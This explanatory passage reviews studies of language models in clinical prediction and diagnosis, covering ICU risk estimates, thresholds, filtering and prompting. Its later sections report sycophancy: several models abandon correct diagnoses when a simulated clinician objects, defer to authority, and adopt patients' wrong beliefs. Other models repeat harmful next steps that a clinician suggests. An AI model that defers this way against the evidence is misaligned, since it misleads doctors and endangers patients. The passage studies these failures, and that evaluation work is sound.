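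Succi's concern about patients is more persuasive. In the interview, he asks whether a model that pursues the wrong possibilities might delay a stroke patient's care by an hour. A longer list can cause this kind of harm, but the all-or-nothing score does not distinguish it from a list that leaves out the stroke. For the woman with chest tightness, a list with heart attack, muscle strain and one far-fetched disease would fail, although it would probably still get her a troponin test. A list with only muscle strain and anxiety would receive the same score, although she might go home without the test.

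## Predicting deterioration in intensive care

In intensive care, a model may estimate a patient's risk every few hours, and the software may include the last estimate in the next prompt. Unlike the triage models, a model used this way can give the wrong weight to its own earlier estimate as well as to the patient's details.

### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

A risk prediction is the probability of a defined event within a defined time, such as a 30% chance that a patient will need a ventilator in the next 24 hours. Discrimination is how well the predictions rank patients by risk. It is usually measured by AUROC, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the same quantity as the AUC in the pneumonia project.

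The Brier score measures how close the probabilities are to what happened. For N predictions pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not),

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A lower score is better, and predicting 50% for every patient gives a score of 0.25. The example below uses four invented patients and two sets of predictions, where each prediction in the second set is half the corresponding one in the first.

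| Patient | Needed a ventilator | Prediction | Squared error | Halved prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| B | Yes | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| C | No | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| D | No | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Pairing each patient who needed a ventilator with each who did not gives four pairs. The first set of predictions ranks three of them correctly (only B and C are in the wrong order), so its AUROC is 0.75. Its Brier score is 0.80/4 = 0.20. Halving the predictions leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged but raises the Brier score to 1.10/4 = 0.275. If the hospital calls a doctor whenever the predicted risk reaches 50%, it will call one for A and C using the first set, but for nobody using the halved predictions.

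### When the prompt includes the previous estimate

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested whether a model's earlier estimates improve its later ones. They used records of 2,000 intensive-care patients from the same Boston hospital as the triage studies. Half of the patients later needed invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube in the windpipe. The researchers matched each of these patients with one who did not need ventilation but was of the same sex, of similar age and in the same type of unit.

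The study used 6,580 snapshots of patient data, taken 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission and only before any ventilation began. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, estimated the risk of ventilation within the next 24 hours. For each patient's later snapshots, it made the estimate twice, once from the current data alone and once with its previous assessment added. That assessment contained the earlier probability and the evidence the model had listed for and against deterioration.

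Adding the previous assessment increased the error in 46.2% of the 4,580 later snapshots and reduced it in 30.3%. On average the error grew by 3.6 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another 2,000 patients and a different outcome, the start of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the error increased in 46.7% of snapshots and decreased in 28.8%.

The previous assessment added little to the current data, which already summarised the last 24 hours, because every snapshot was taken within 24 hours of admission. It should therefore have had little effect on a good predictor's estimate. But Qwen3-8B's estimate changed by 14.9 points on average, more often upwards than downwards, and the average estimate rose by 9.5 points.

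This rise probably explains much of the harm. Ventilation followed within 24 hours for fewer than half of the snapshots, so raising the estimates would make more of them worse than better. If the average rise was the same whether or not ventilation followed, the reported figures imply that ventilation followed about 31% of the later snapshots. A hospital could correct a uniform rise by lowering every estimate, but that would not correct a model that keeps a wrong estimate for particular patients. The comparison does not show how much of the error was of this second kind.

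### Changing the old estimate or the new evidence

In one of two controlled experiments, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data identical and changed only the number that the prompt gave as the model's previous risk estimate. Raising that number from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 points on average, or about 3 points for every 10. For vasopressors, the increase was 24.5 points. The average error was 59 points when the supplied number suggested the wrong outcome, such as 90% for a patient who did not need ventilation, compared with 33 points when it suggested the right one.

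The model had little reason to give the earlier estimate so much weight, because this prompt described it as the model's own and left the fields for supporting evidence empty. An earlier opinion can deserve weight in other cases, such as when a doctor hears "90%" from a colleague who has just examined the patient.

In the other experiment, the researchers kept the previous assessment fixed and invented new breathing measurements. Each set was worse or better than the patient's last measurements by one of three amounts. The last two columns show the average change in estimated risk, in percentage points.

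| Strength | Breaths per minute | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen supply | Risk after worsening | Risk after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4 | 2 points | 1 L/min | +16.4 | −11.7 |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 points | 2 L/min | +30.9 | −18.7 |
| Strong | 14 | 7 points | 4 L/min | +45.2 | −25.6 |

Much of this is encouraging. The estimate moved in the right direction at least 87% of the time, stronger evidence moved it further, and repeating the old measurements hardly moved it. However, worsening moved it more than improvement did.

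Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a patient's risk of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. The researchers therefore divided each change by the largest possible change in the same direction. A rise from 20% to 50% becomes 30/80, or 0.38, and a fall from 20% to 10% becomes 10/20, or 0.50. After this adjustment, worsening still had a larger effect than improvement for moderate and strong evidence, by 0.06 and 0.16 respectively, but improvement had a slightly larger effect for subtle evidence.

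The adjustment does not account for limits on the measurements themselves. *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues, 2026) reports a median oxygen saturation of 98% and a median of 19 breaths per minute for intensive-care patients from the same database. From 98%, saturation can fall by 7 points but rise by only 2. A patient whose breathing changes from 19 breaths per minute to either 33 or 5 is in trouble. Zeng and Zhang kept the changes within physiological bounds, which must have made many of the improvements smaller than the deteriorations they were meant to match. Some of the asymmetry may therefore be reasonable. If the rest is real, the model would be slow to lower its risk estimate for a recovering patient, who might then occupy an intensive-care bed that someone else needs.

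### A check that discards most revisions

Instructions did not solve the problem. One told the model to assess the current data before looking at its previous assessment, and another warned that the previous assessment might be wrong or out of date. Each reduced the influence of the old estimate by less than 1.5 points. The first did not clearly change the error, and the second increased it slightly.

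Zeng and Zhang then tried a rule outside the model, which they call Evidence-Validated Longitudinal Update (EVLU). It works as follows.

1. Obtain one estimate without the previous assessment and one with it. The difference between them is the revision.
2. Compare seven breathing and blood-gas measurements with those in the last snapshot. Each counts +1 if it has clearly worsened, −1 if it has clearly improved, and 0 otherwise.
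3. Add up the counts. Keep the revision only if the total is at least 2 in either direction and has the same sign as the revision. Otherwise use the estimate made without the previous assessment.

Suppose the estimate is 45% without the previous assessment and 60% with it. If the patient's oxygen saturation has fallen from 95% to 91% and her oxygen supply has doubled from 2 to 4 litres a minute, the total is 2 and the estimate stays at 60%. If only the saturation has changed, the total is 1 and the estimate returns to 45%.

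Without the rule, 60.4% of the revisions that changed the error made it worse, compared with 46.9% of those the rule kept. The rule clearly did better than random selection, but it kept only 258 of 3,503 revisions. This means it discarded about 2,000 harmful revisions and about 1,250 helpful ones, and kept roughly 120 harmful and 140 helpful ones. Requiring a total of 3 instead of 2 lowered the harmful share to 41.6%, but it also reduced the share of later snapshots in which the revision was kept from 5.6% to 1.7%.

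Even the revisions that the rule kept did not reduce the average error. The estimate made without the previous assessment already reflects the new measurements, so the revision may count them twice. A hospital using this model would do just as well to leave the previous assessment out of the prompt.

### Finding evidence in a long record

Without the previous assessment, the model has to work from the record each time, and a real record is much longer than Zeng and Zhang's tidy summaries. Basu (2026), in *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, examined whether a fact's position in the record affects whether a model uses it. The data came from MedAlign, a collection of clinicians' questions about 275 patients at Stanford. Basu located the answers to 270 questions in the patients' records and scored the responses of six older models, including versions of GPT-4.

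Accuracy was highest, at 59.5%, when the answer lay 20–30% of the way through the record, and lowest, at 37.6%, when it lay 70–80% of the way through. This 22-point gap could matter a great deal if the answer was that another doctor had stopped a drug because of a dangerous reaction. But the comparison is between the best and worst of ten positions, and both figures are very uncertain. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 71% at the best position and from 23% to 53% at the worst.

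Basu attributes the gap to language models' known tendency to miss information in the middle of a long text, but the averages hardly support this. Accuracy was 43.2% in the middle of the record (30–70% of the way through) and 45.2% elsewhere, and both the best and the worst positions were outside the middle. The study also did not move the same fact to different places, so the questions with answers late in the record may have been harder. The average record had about 78,000 tokens (pieces of words), while the GPT-4 versions could accept only about 32,000, so no model could read such a record in one pass.

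Basu also proposes a small program that selects 20 sentences for the model to read. On 83 questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 25.3% correctly with this selection and 3.6% with as much of the record as would fit. Yet the selection contained a sentence matching the answer for only 34.9% of the questions. When Basu gave the model the sentence with the answer, along with five recent events, it got 10.8% right. Some questions need several facts, which may partly explain the lower score, but it is hard to recommend the program when supplying the sentence with the answer worked less well.

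### When a shifted estimate crosses a treatment threshold

Whether a shifted estimate changes a patient's care depends on where the hospital decides to act. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, start from a standard rule for the treatment threshold:

p* = harm / (harm + benefit).

Here, harm is how much worse off treatment leaves a patient who does not need it, and benefit is how much it helps a patient who does. Treatment is worthwhile when the patient's risk is above p*.

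Suppose the woman with the heart attack is now in intensive care with fluid collecting in her lungs. A senior doctor can review her and prepare for ventilation. If failing to review a patient who will need a ventilator is four times as bad as an unnecessary review, a review is justified when her risk of needing a ventilator is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

Suppose a patient's true risk of needing a ventilator is 30%, and the model gives 30% when its previous estimate was 60%. Zeng and Zhang's average shift of about 3 percentage points for every 10-point difference in the previous estimate suggests that, with the same measurements but a previous estimate of 10%, the model would give about 15%. She would then not be reviewed. If the harm of an unnecessary review counts as 1 and the harm of a missed one as 4, the expected harm is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 with a review and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 without one. Among 100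 patients like her, 30 would need a ventilator without a senior doctor having prepared for it.

An old estimate can also push the new one too high. If her true risk is 15% and the new estimate is 30%, the doctor reviews her, and 85 of 100 such reviews are unnecessary. This would probably be the more common error, since Qwen3-8B's previous assessments usually raised its estimates. A shift from 60% to 86% would not change the decision, because both estimates are above the threshold. To judge the danger, a hospital would have to count how many patients are moved across its own threshold, because the average error does not show this.

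A patient's care can depend on whether a risk score reaches an alert threshold. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied the Epic Deterioration Index, a statistical model that scores patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. On four general wards at Stanford, a score of 65 triggered an alert, and the patient's nurse and doctor then went through a checklist together. Patients who score just above and just below 65 are very similar, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert.

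At the threshold, the alert reduced the share of patients who had an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The estimate was imprecise (0.8 to 20.1 points), and there was no clear effect on deaths. Still, a two-point error in the score could determine whether a patient got the extra attention that followed an alert.

### Whether language models respond to unequal costs

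A hospital might tell a language model how bad each kind of error is and let it decide which patients to flag. Liu and colleagues tested this with four open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, using data on 768 women, some of whom developed diabetes. The models classified each woman's risk as high or low. Each prompt used one of three wordings to describe a missed case as up to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, or the reverse.

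A model that used this information properly would lean towards "high" as the penalty for missed cases rose and towards "low" as the penalty for false alarms rose. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed this test. Both involved larger models and the original wording, and both models failed when the researchers rephrased the instruction. In most of the failures, raising either penalty shifted the answers in the same direction. With one wording, Qwen-2.5-32B became less inclined to answer "high" as the penalty for missed cases rose.

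The researchers could use the models' internal activity to separate women who developed diabetes from those who did not, with an AUROC of about 0.83, similar to ordinary statistical methods. They could also use it to tell which error the prompt had described as worse, but the models had difficulty combining the two kinds of information.

When the prompt did not specify how harmful a missed case or a false alarm would be, the models had to choose their own threshold for high risk. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 93% of the women who developed diabetes as high risk, but also 53% of those who did not. That many false alarms might be acceptable if the next step is a cheap blood test, but not if it is a risky treatment. The models are old and small by current standards, and the researchers did not test extended reasoning. A safer design would have the model estimate the probability and ordinary software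 apply the threshold, but that works only if the estimated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs.

### What carries over to better predictors

Qwen3-8B predicted ventilation too poorly for any hospital to use it for that purpose. Its AUROC was 0.545 without its previous assessments and 0.541 with them. Its Brier scores were 0.281 and 0.284, both worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every patient a 50% probability. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) cites AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.75 for simple bedside scores that predict death or transfer to intensive care. Zeng and Zhang's task was harder in one respect, because their matching removed age, sex and type of unit as clues.

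The poor accuracy limits what we can conclude from the 46.2% figure. A good predictor's previous estimate might deserve some weight, but if a model can barely predict who will deteriorate, its previous estimate is mostly noise and deserves none. The 26-point effect is more worrying because it does not depend on the model's accuracy, but the researchers measured it only in Qwen3-8B.

The researchers repeated the basic comparison in seven other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters. Previous assessments increased the average error in all seven, though by only 0.4 points in one. The excess of harmful changes was lower in the larger Qwen and Mistral models than in the smaller ones, but higher in the larger MedGemma model than in its smaller version. We can't infer from these results how the strongest current models would behave.

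A stronger model can rank patients much better and still give misleading percentages. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.3 Instant predicted which of 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain would die in hospital. Its AUROC was 0.861 to 0.874, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.913 for a statistical model trained on other patients from the same hospitals. At a threshold of 50%, GPT-5.3 with the simplest prompt flagged 83 of the 86 patients who died and about 154 of the 349 who survived, while the trained model flagged 50 who died and 17 who survived. The threshold that best balanced missed deaths against false alarms was 16% for the trained model and between 74% and 88% for GPT-5.3. A hospital that acted on every predicted risk of 20% or more would therefore get a very large number of alerts from GPT-5.3.

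The two models also ranked the 18 patient variables differently by relevance, with a correlation of only 0.32 to 0.47 between their rankings. GPT-5.3 ranked the patient's motor response, a standard part of assessing a coma, near the top, while the trained model gave it little weight. The trained model may have obtained the same information from related measurements, so this difference does not show that GPT-5.3 was wrong.

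Relying on a supplied estimate can be useful if the estimate is good. López Alcaraz and colleagues built a predictor for intensive care and gave its probabilities to four clinicians and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, after each had judged 20 cases without them. With the probabilities, the Youden index (the share of affected patients correctly flagged minus the share of unaffected patients wrongly flagged) rose by an average of 0.12 for the clinicians and 0.16 for the language models. For ventilation, Claude's index rose from 0.30 to 0.80 while GPT-5.2's fell from 0.30 to 0.20, though with 20 cases a few patients make a large difference.

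That predictor had an AUROC of 0.97 for invasive ventilation. This is not comparable with Qwen3-8B's 0.545, because more than half of the samples involved patients who had already been on a ventilator, and it is easier to predict that ventilation will continue than that it will start. Purpose-built predictors like this one usually calculate risk from measurements each time, so the old estimate doesn't affect them unless somebody adds it as an input.

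AI warning scores are not always better than simple tools. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 hospital encounters. NEWS, which a nurse can calculate by hand, outperformed the Epic index that Gallo and colleagues studied. At their high-risk thresholds, NEWS typically gave 8 hours' warning and the Epic index 1 hour. The best score, a machine learning model called eCART, gave 11 hours. The Epic index may still have helped at Stanford because its alert brought a nurse and a doctor together to discuss the patient.

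The strongest evidence of benefit comes from CONCERN, a machine learning system that uses nurses' records. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, it calculates risk partly from how often and when nurses assess a patient, since nurses check more often when something worries them. In a randomized trial of 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, in-hospital mortality was 0.55% in the units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others.

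The timing of a nurse's visit is evidently relevant to predicting deterioration, although it does not directly measure the patient's condition. It also depends on the care patients receive, as did the survival of asthmatic patients in the pneumonia data, so clinicians need to be cautious about acting on a low score. If nurses checked a patient less often because of a low score, the next score could fall further even if the patient had not improved.

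## How what a clinician tells the model changes its advice

The earlier risk estimate in Zeng and Zhang's prompts came from the model itself. When a physician consults a chatbot, the influence comes from the physician, who chooses which parts of the case to share and often adds an opinion about them. That opinion may be the most useful or most misleading part of the prompt.

### How much of the case physicians enter

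In an earlier randomized trial, GPT-4 scored higher when given whole written cases than physicians did when they used it on the same cases. One possible reason was that the physicians had told it too little. To investigate, Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 US physicians who had tried GPT-4 on three practice cases, then examined the chat logs from the earlier trial and a second one. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* describes the four patterns they found, which the table illustrates with invented entries about the woman with chest tightness. Nine of the physicians had used more than one pattern.

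| Pattern | What the physician enters | Example | Interviewed physicians who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-paster | The whole case | Her full history, examination and ECG report | 15 |
| Selective copy-paster | Sections that seem relevant | Her symptoms and the ECG report | 6 |
| Summarizer | A summary in the physician's own words | "61-year-old woman, chest tightness after moving furniture, some nausea" | 4 |
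| Searcher | A short question | "How long does a strained chest muscle hurt?" | 7 |

Copy-pasters mostly wanted to save effort or get a fuller answer. Selective copy-pasters and summarizers wanted to keep irrelevant details away from the model, a reasonable aim because such details can easily mislead it. But they could only remove what they themselves thought irrelevant. One physician who tried both methods noticed that the chatbot, when given the whole case, picked up details the physician had left out of the summary. Searchers often knew roughly what they would answer and needed one or two facts.

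Across 95 diagnostic cases and 158 treatment cases from the two trials, no pattern was associated with higher scores. The amount of information could still affect the model's advice, because the scores were for the physicians' final answers, and every physician had the full case on the screen, whatever they typed. The physicians also chose their own patterns. If they searched when a case was easy and pasted everything when they were stuck, pasting could have helped them without being associated with higher scores. Siden and colleagues acknowledge a high risk of this kind of confounding.

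Missing information matters when there is no physician to fill the gaps. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) removed one category of information at a time from examination questions and tested eight models, all now old, on the rest. On MedQA, accuracy fell most without the physical examination or the test results. On the harder Medbullets questions, it fell most without the history of the symptoms. The summary in the table leaves out the woman's diabetes and her ECG. The search query is worse because it contains the doctor's diagnosis and nothing that could contradict it.

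### Whether the physician or the model goes first

A physician who enters the whole case can still influence the model by adding an opinion. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently and then compare its analysis with the physician's. One group saw the model's analysis before writing their own, while the other wrote theirs first and entered it along with the case.

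Physicians scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% when they used only conventional resources. The overall difference between the model-first and physician-first groups was not statistically clear, but the model-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

The model's analysis was less independent than its instructions required. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% of the time when the model did. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The 3% is surprisingly low, since physicians who went second had seen the model's list and could have borrowed from it. Some may have deliberately named diagnoses the model had missed. If so, the difference between 48% and 3% overstates how much the model copied.

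### Measuring content steering

Some of the same researchers then ran a larger experiment that avoids this problem by using the same clinician's list in every comparison. They took 61 case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published between 2024 and 2026, and cut each one off before the discussion of the diagnosis. They tested eight models, several of them with different amounts of reasoning, which made 21 configurations. Each configuration answered every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

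1. The model received the case alone.
2. It also received expert reasoning, which consisted of the diagnoses that the journal's clinicians had considered, including the correct one, and the tests that led to it.
3. It also received misleading reasoning, which was the same list of diagnoses without the correct one, and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose.

One patient had pernicious anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells caused by poor absorption of vitamin B12. The expert input included this diagnosis and recommended measuring vitamin B12. The misleading input left out the diagnosis and recommended high-dose steroids, antibiotics, a full-body CT scan, and discharge with iron tablets.

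The prompt told the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. Some agreement is still to be expected, because a model and a clinician who read the same case will often think of the same diseases. Content steering is only the agreement beyond that. If C is the clinician's list, A₀ the model's list from the case alone and A₁ its list after seeing C, then

steering = average of |A₁ ∩ C| − average of |A₀ ∩ C|,

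where |A ∩ C| is the number of items that the two lists share. Suppose a doctor lists muscle strain, anxiety, acid reflux and rib inflammation for the woman with chest tightness. If the model names two of these on average without seeing the list and 3.5 after seeing it, the steering is 1.5 diagnoses.

When the models saw only the case, 65.8% of their answers shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's reasoning. After they saw that reasoning, 93.5% did, an increase of 27.7 percentage points. For next steps, the share rose by 33.5 points, from 20.3% to 53.8%. The clinician's reasoning therefore influenced the models' recommendations for tests and other diagnostic steps more than their diagnoses, at least by this measure.

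### What good and bad reasoning did to the diagnosis

Expert reasoning made all 21 configurations more likely to include the correct diagnosis in their lists, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Misleading reasoning made them less likely to include it, by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21. The table shows how often six of the configurations included the correct diagnosis.

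| Configuration | Case alone | With expert reasoning | With misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no extended thinking | 74.3% | 94.5% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

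The models gained much more from good input than they lost from bad, but some of the gain may have come from copying. The expert list always contained the correct diagnosis, so a model that repeated the whole list would have scored 100%. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate this repetition from better reasoning. The models also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often, which copying a list would not obviously achieve. However, the expert's recommended next steps gave a strong hint, since a doctor who recommends measuring vitamin B12 probably suspects a deficiency.

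The accuracy the model gains from seeing a correct list also matters less to the patient than the accuracy it loses from seeing a wrong one. When the doctor's list contains the correct diagnosis, the doctor has already thought of it, and the model's repetition adds at most some confidence and a better ranking. When the list lacks it, the model may be the only source that could suggest it. GPT-4o named the correct diagnosis in 57% of cases when it saw no list and in 27% when it saw a list that lacked the diagnosis. A hospital that bought it to catch missed diagnoses would have lost about half of that benefit by showing it the doctor's list.

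The misleading lists left out the right diagnosis but contained no arguments against it or for a wrong one. The prompt asked for three to seven diagnoses, so a model that copied five from the doctor could add at most two of its own, which may explain part of the loss.

These lists were artificial, but the researchers also gave GPT-4o what real clinicians had written about six cases in the trial by Everett and colleagues. In 25 of the 92 submissions, the clinician had missed both the diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. On three of the cases, GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis every time, with or without such a submission. On a fourth, the share of responses that included it fell from 100% to 77.5%, and on a fifth, which nine clinicians had missed, it fell from 90% to 2.2%. The average effect of bad input may therefore be of little use to a hospital, because most of the harm can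 come from a few cases that many doctors also miss.

### How often models repeated harmful next steps

A wrong next step is an instruction, so it can be more harmful than a wrong diagnosis on a list, which may have no effect. Clinicians rated the misleading next steps on a World Health Organization scale and judged 246 of them capable of harm. "Mild" meant brief symptoms that needed little treatment, "severe" meant the patient would need a life-saving or other major intervention, and "death" meant the step would probably cause or hasten death. When two clinicians rated the same steps, they chose the same level 78% of the time.

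The table gives the average share of harmful steps that the 21 configurations repeated.

| Possible harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 answers | Repeated in more than half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The models repeated the most dangerous suggestions least often, so they were evidently not just copying. The first column overstates the risk from a single answer, because a step that a model repeats 5% of the time has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of appearing at least once in 20 answers. The figures also include any harmful steps that a model would have proposed from the case alone, so they do not measure only the effect of the clinician's suggestions.

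Results varied widely between models. GPT-4o repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps in more than half of its answers, and Llama-3.3-70B repeated 33.3%. Google's models, including Gemini 3 Pro, were the most resistant to harmful suggestions, but they also made less use of good ones. Gemini configurations consistently adopted only 51% to 55% of the expert's helpful next steps, whereas GPT-4o adopted 96%. GPT-4o seems to have adopted most of the clinician's suggestions regardless of their quality.

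### Filtering repeated answers

The simplest remedy is a majority filter. The software gives the model the same prompt 20 times and keeps only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. In the table, this reduces the potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. It would also discard 20.5% of the expert's helpful steps, which the researchers consider a good trade.

The comparison makes the filter look better than it is, because a doctor normally sees one answer, not everything that appeared in 20. The filter's value depends on how it changes the chance that a given step reaches the doctor. A harmful step that appears in 20% of answers would get through the filter less than once in a thousand times. But a step that appears in 60% of answers would get through about 76% of the time, so the filter would make it more likely to reach the doctor. The filter therefore works well against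 harmful steps that a model repeats occasionally, but badly against those it repeats in most of its answers, as GPT-4o did with some potentially fatal steps.

The filter can also turn an error of commission into an error of omission. If a model recommends a troponin test for the woman with chest tightness in eight of 20 answers, the filter will remove that recommendation. The 20.5% figure does not capture this risk because it counts only steps the expert had already suggested, and in practice the most valuable suggestion is often one the doctor has not made.

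### Telling the model that the doctor may be wrong

The researchers also tested three changes to the prompt with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One described the user as an inexperienced clinician prone to mistakes. Another added a note to the clinician's reasoning saying that the clinician was unsure of it and wanted an unbiased analysis. The third did both.

All three prompts restored GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash to about the rate at which they included the correct diagnosis without any clinician input. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also recovered, and with the statement of uncertainty it did slightly better than when left alone (73.0% against 70.5%). None of the prompts removed the benefit of expert reasoning. They helped less with the ranking of the correct diagnosis, and for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash they hardly improved it. (The published example of the misleading input with the added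 uncertainty contains the correct diagnosis, but this is probably a copying mistake, since the models would otherwise have included it far more often.)

The prompts also made the models repeat harmful steps less often. The share of moderately harmful steps that the three models repeated in most of their answers fell from 24.2% to 1.2%, and the share of severely harmful ones fell from 7.7% to 0.5%. The share of potentially fatal steps fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of those steps at least once with the ordinary prompt and between 37.0% and 51.9% with the new ones. There were apparently only 27 potentially fatal steps, so one or two could shift these percentages noticeably, but the prompts clearly did not stop the models from repeating them.

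Lim and colleagues found that a false opinion misled the older models more when it said other physicians had "ruled out" the correct answer than when it said the answer "might not be" correct. It also misled them more when it came from an experienced physician. A doctor who is unsure should therefore say so in the prompt. However, the doctor most likely to mislead the model is wrong but feels certain, and so has no reason to add a warning. The software would have to add one to every prompt automatically, and the results suggest that it could do so without losing the benefit of good input. The researchers measured that benefit only for diagnoses, though, so the warning prompts may also have suppressed some helpful next steps.

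### When the doctor disagrees with the model

A doctor can also object after seeing the model's answer. The researchers asked each model to choose one diagnosis from its list, then had a simulated clinician argue against the choice. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if it was right. The researchers used only cases in which the correct diagnosis was already on the model's list.

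| Configuration | Changed a wrong answer to the correct one | Changed a correct answer to the wrong one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 18.9 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5.3 |

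The ideal model would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B changed their answers in response to almost any argument, so a doctor could learn nothing from their agreement. The reasoning version of Qwen3 rarely changed its answer, even when it was wrong. GPT-5 without reasoning was the best of these at telling good arguments from bad, although it still abandoned nearly half of its correct answers. GPT-5 with high reasoning was less likely to change its answer, whether the argument was good or bad, but it was a separate version of the model, so the reasoning may not be the only cause.

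GPT-5 without reasoning accepted the wrong diagnosis more often when the clinician gave reasons for it (45.7%) than when the clinician only stated it (16.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, accepting it 42.9% of the time with reasons and 73.9% without. The researchers suggest that Claude may examine an explicit argument critically but treat a bare statement as authoritative. Because the models differ, a hospital could not teach its doctors one way of arguing that is safe with every model.

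### How much weight a physician's opinion deserves

A model that gives physician judgment more weight will also repeat more of the physician's mistakes, so whether the extra weight helps depends on how often the physician is right when the two disagree. The GPT-5 figures allow a rough calculation for 100 cases in which the physician and the model disagree and one of them is right. If the physician is right in 70, GPT-5 ends up with the correct diagnosis in about 77 cases without reasoning and about 47 with high reasoning. If the physician is right in only 20, the results are about 61 and 80. GPT-5 without reasoning, which defers more to the physician, does better when the physician is right in more than about 40% of disagreements.

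This calculation treats both kinds of failure as equally bad, which they probably are not. If the model rejects a correct diagnosis, the doctor can still act on it, but if the model accepts a wrong one, nobody is left to object and the doctor may feel more confident than before. That favours the model that is less easily swayed, although a doctor may also give up a correct diagnosis because the model disagrees, as many radiologists did with the false mammogram suggestions.

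Models respond differently to an opinion depending on who gives it. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models diagnose 1,035 examination cases, then told them that somebody favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. Final accuracy was 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points lower when the opinion came from experienced clinicians than when it came from neighbours without medical training. When they repeated the test on GPT-5-mini and changed only the source, accuracy was 64.9% with the clinicians and 71.8% with the neighbours. On most of the question sets, the four models built for medicine were more easily swayed by clinicians than the three general models were. MedGemma-27B replaced 320 correct diagnoses with wrong ones after it was given the clinicians' opinion, and 97% of the replacements were the diagnosis the clinicians had suggested. It could have declined to answer, but did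 so in only 77 of the cases it had originally got right.

Trusting clinicians more than neighbours is sensible, but a test in which the clinicians are always wrong makes any such trust look like a fault. Fang and colleagues therefore also described panels of five clinicians split between the correct diagnosis and a wrong one. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 62.4% when one clinician supported the correct diagnosis to 90.0% when four did. The best strategy would have been to ignore the votes, which carried no information because every case appeared with every split. In a hospital, agreement among four out of five physicians who had each examined the patient would be evidence. The experiment shows that the model responds to a majority, but not whether it gives the majority the right weight.

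These were mostly small or older models, but newer ones share this weakness. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna adopted a patient's wrong belief in 15.7% of conversations when the belief resembled the correct diagnosis, and changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%.

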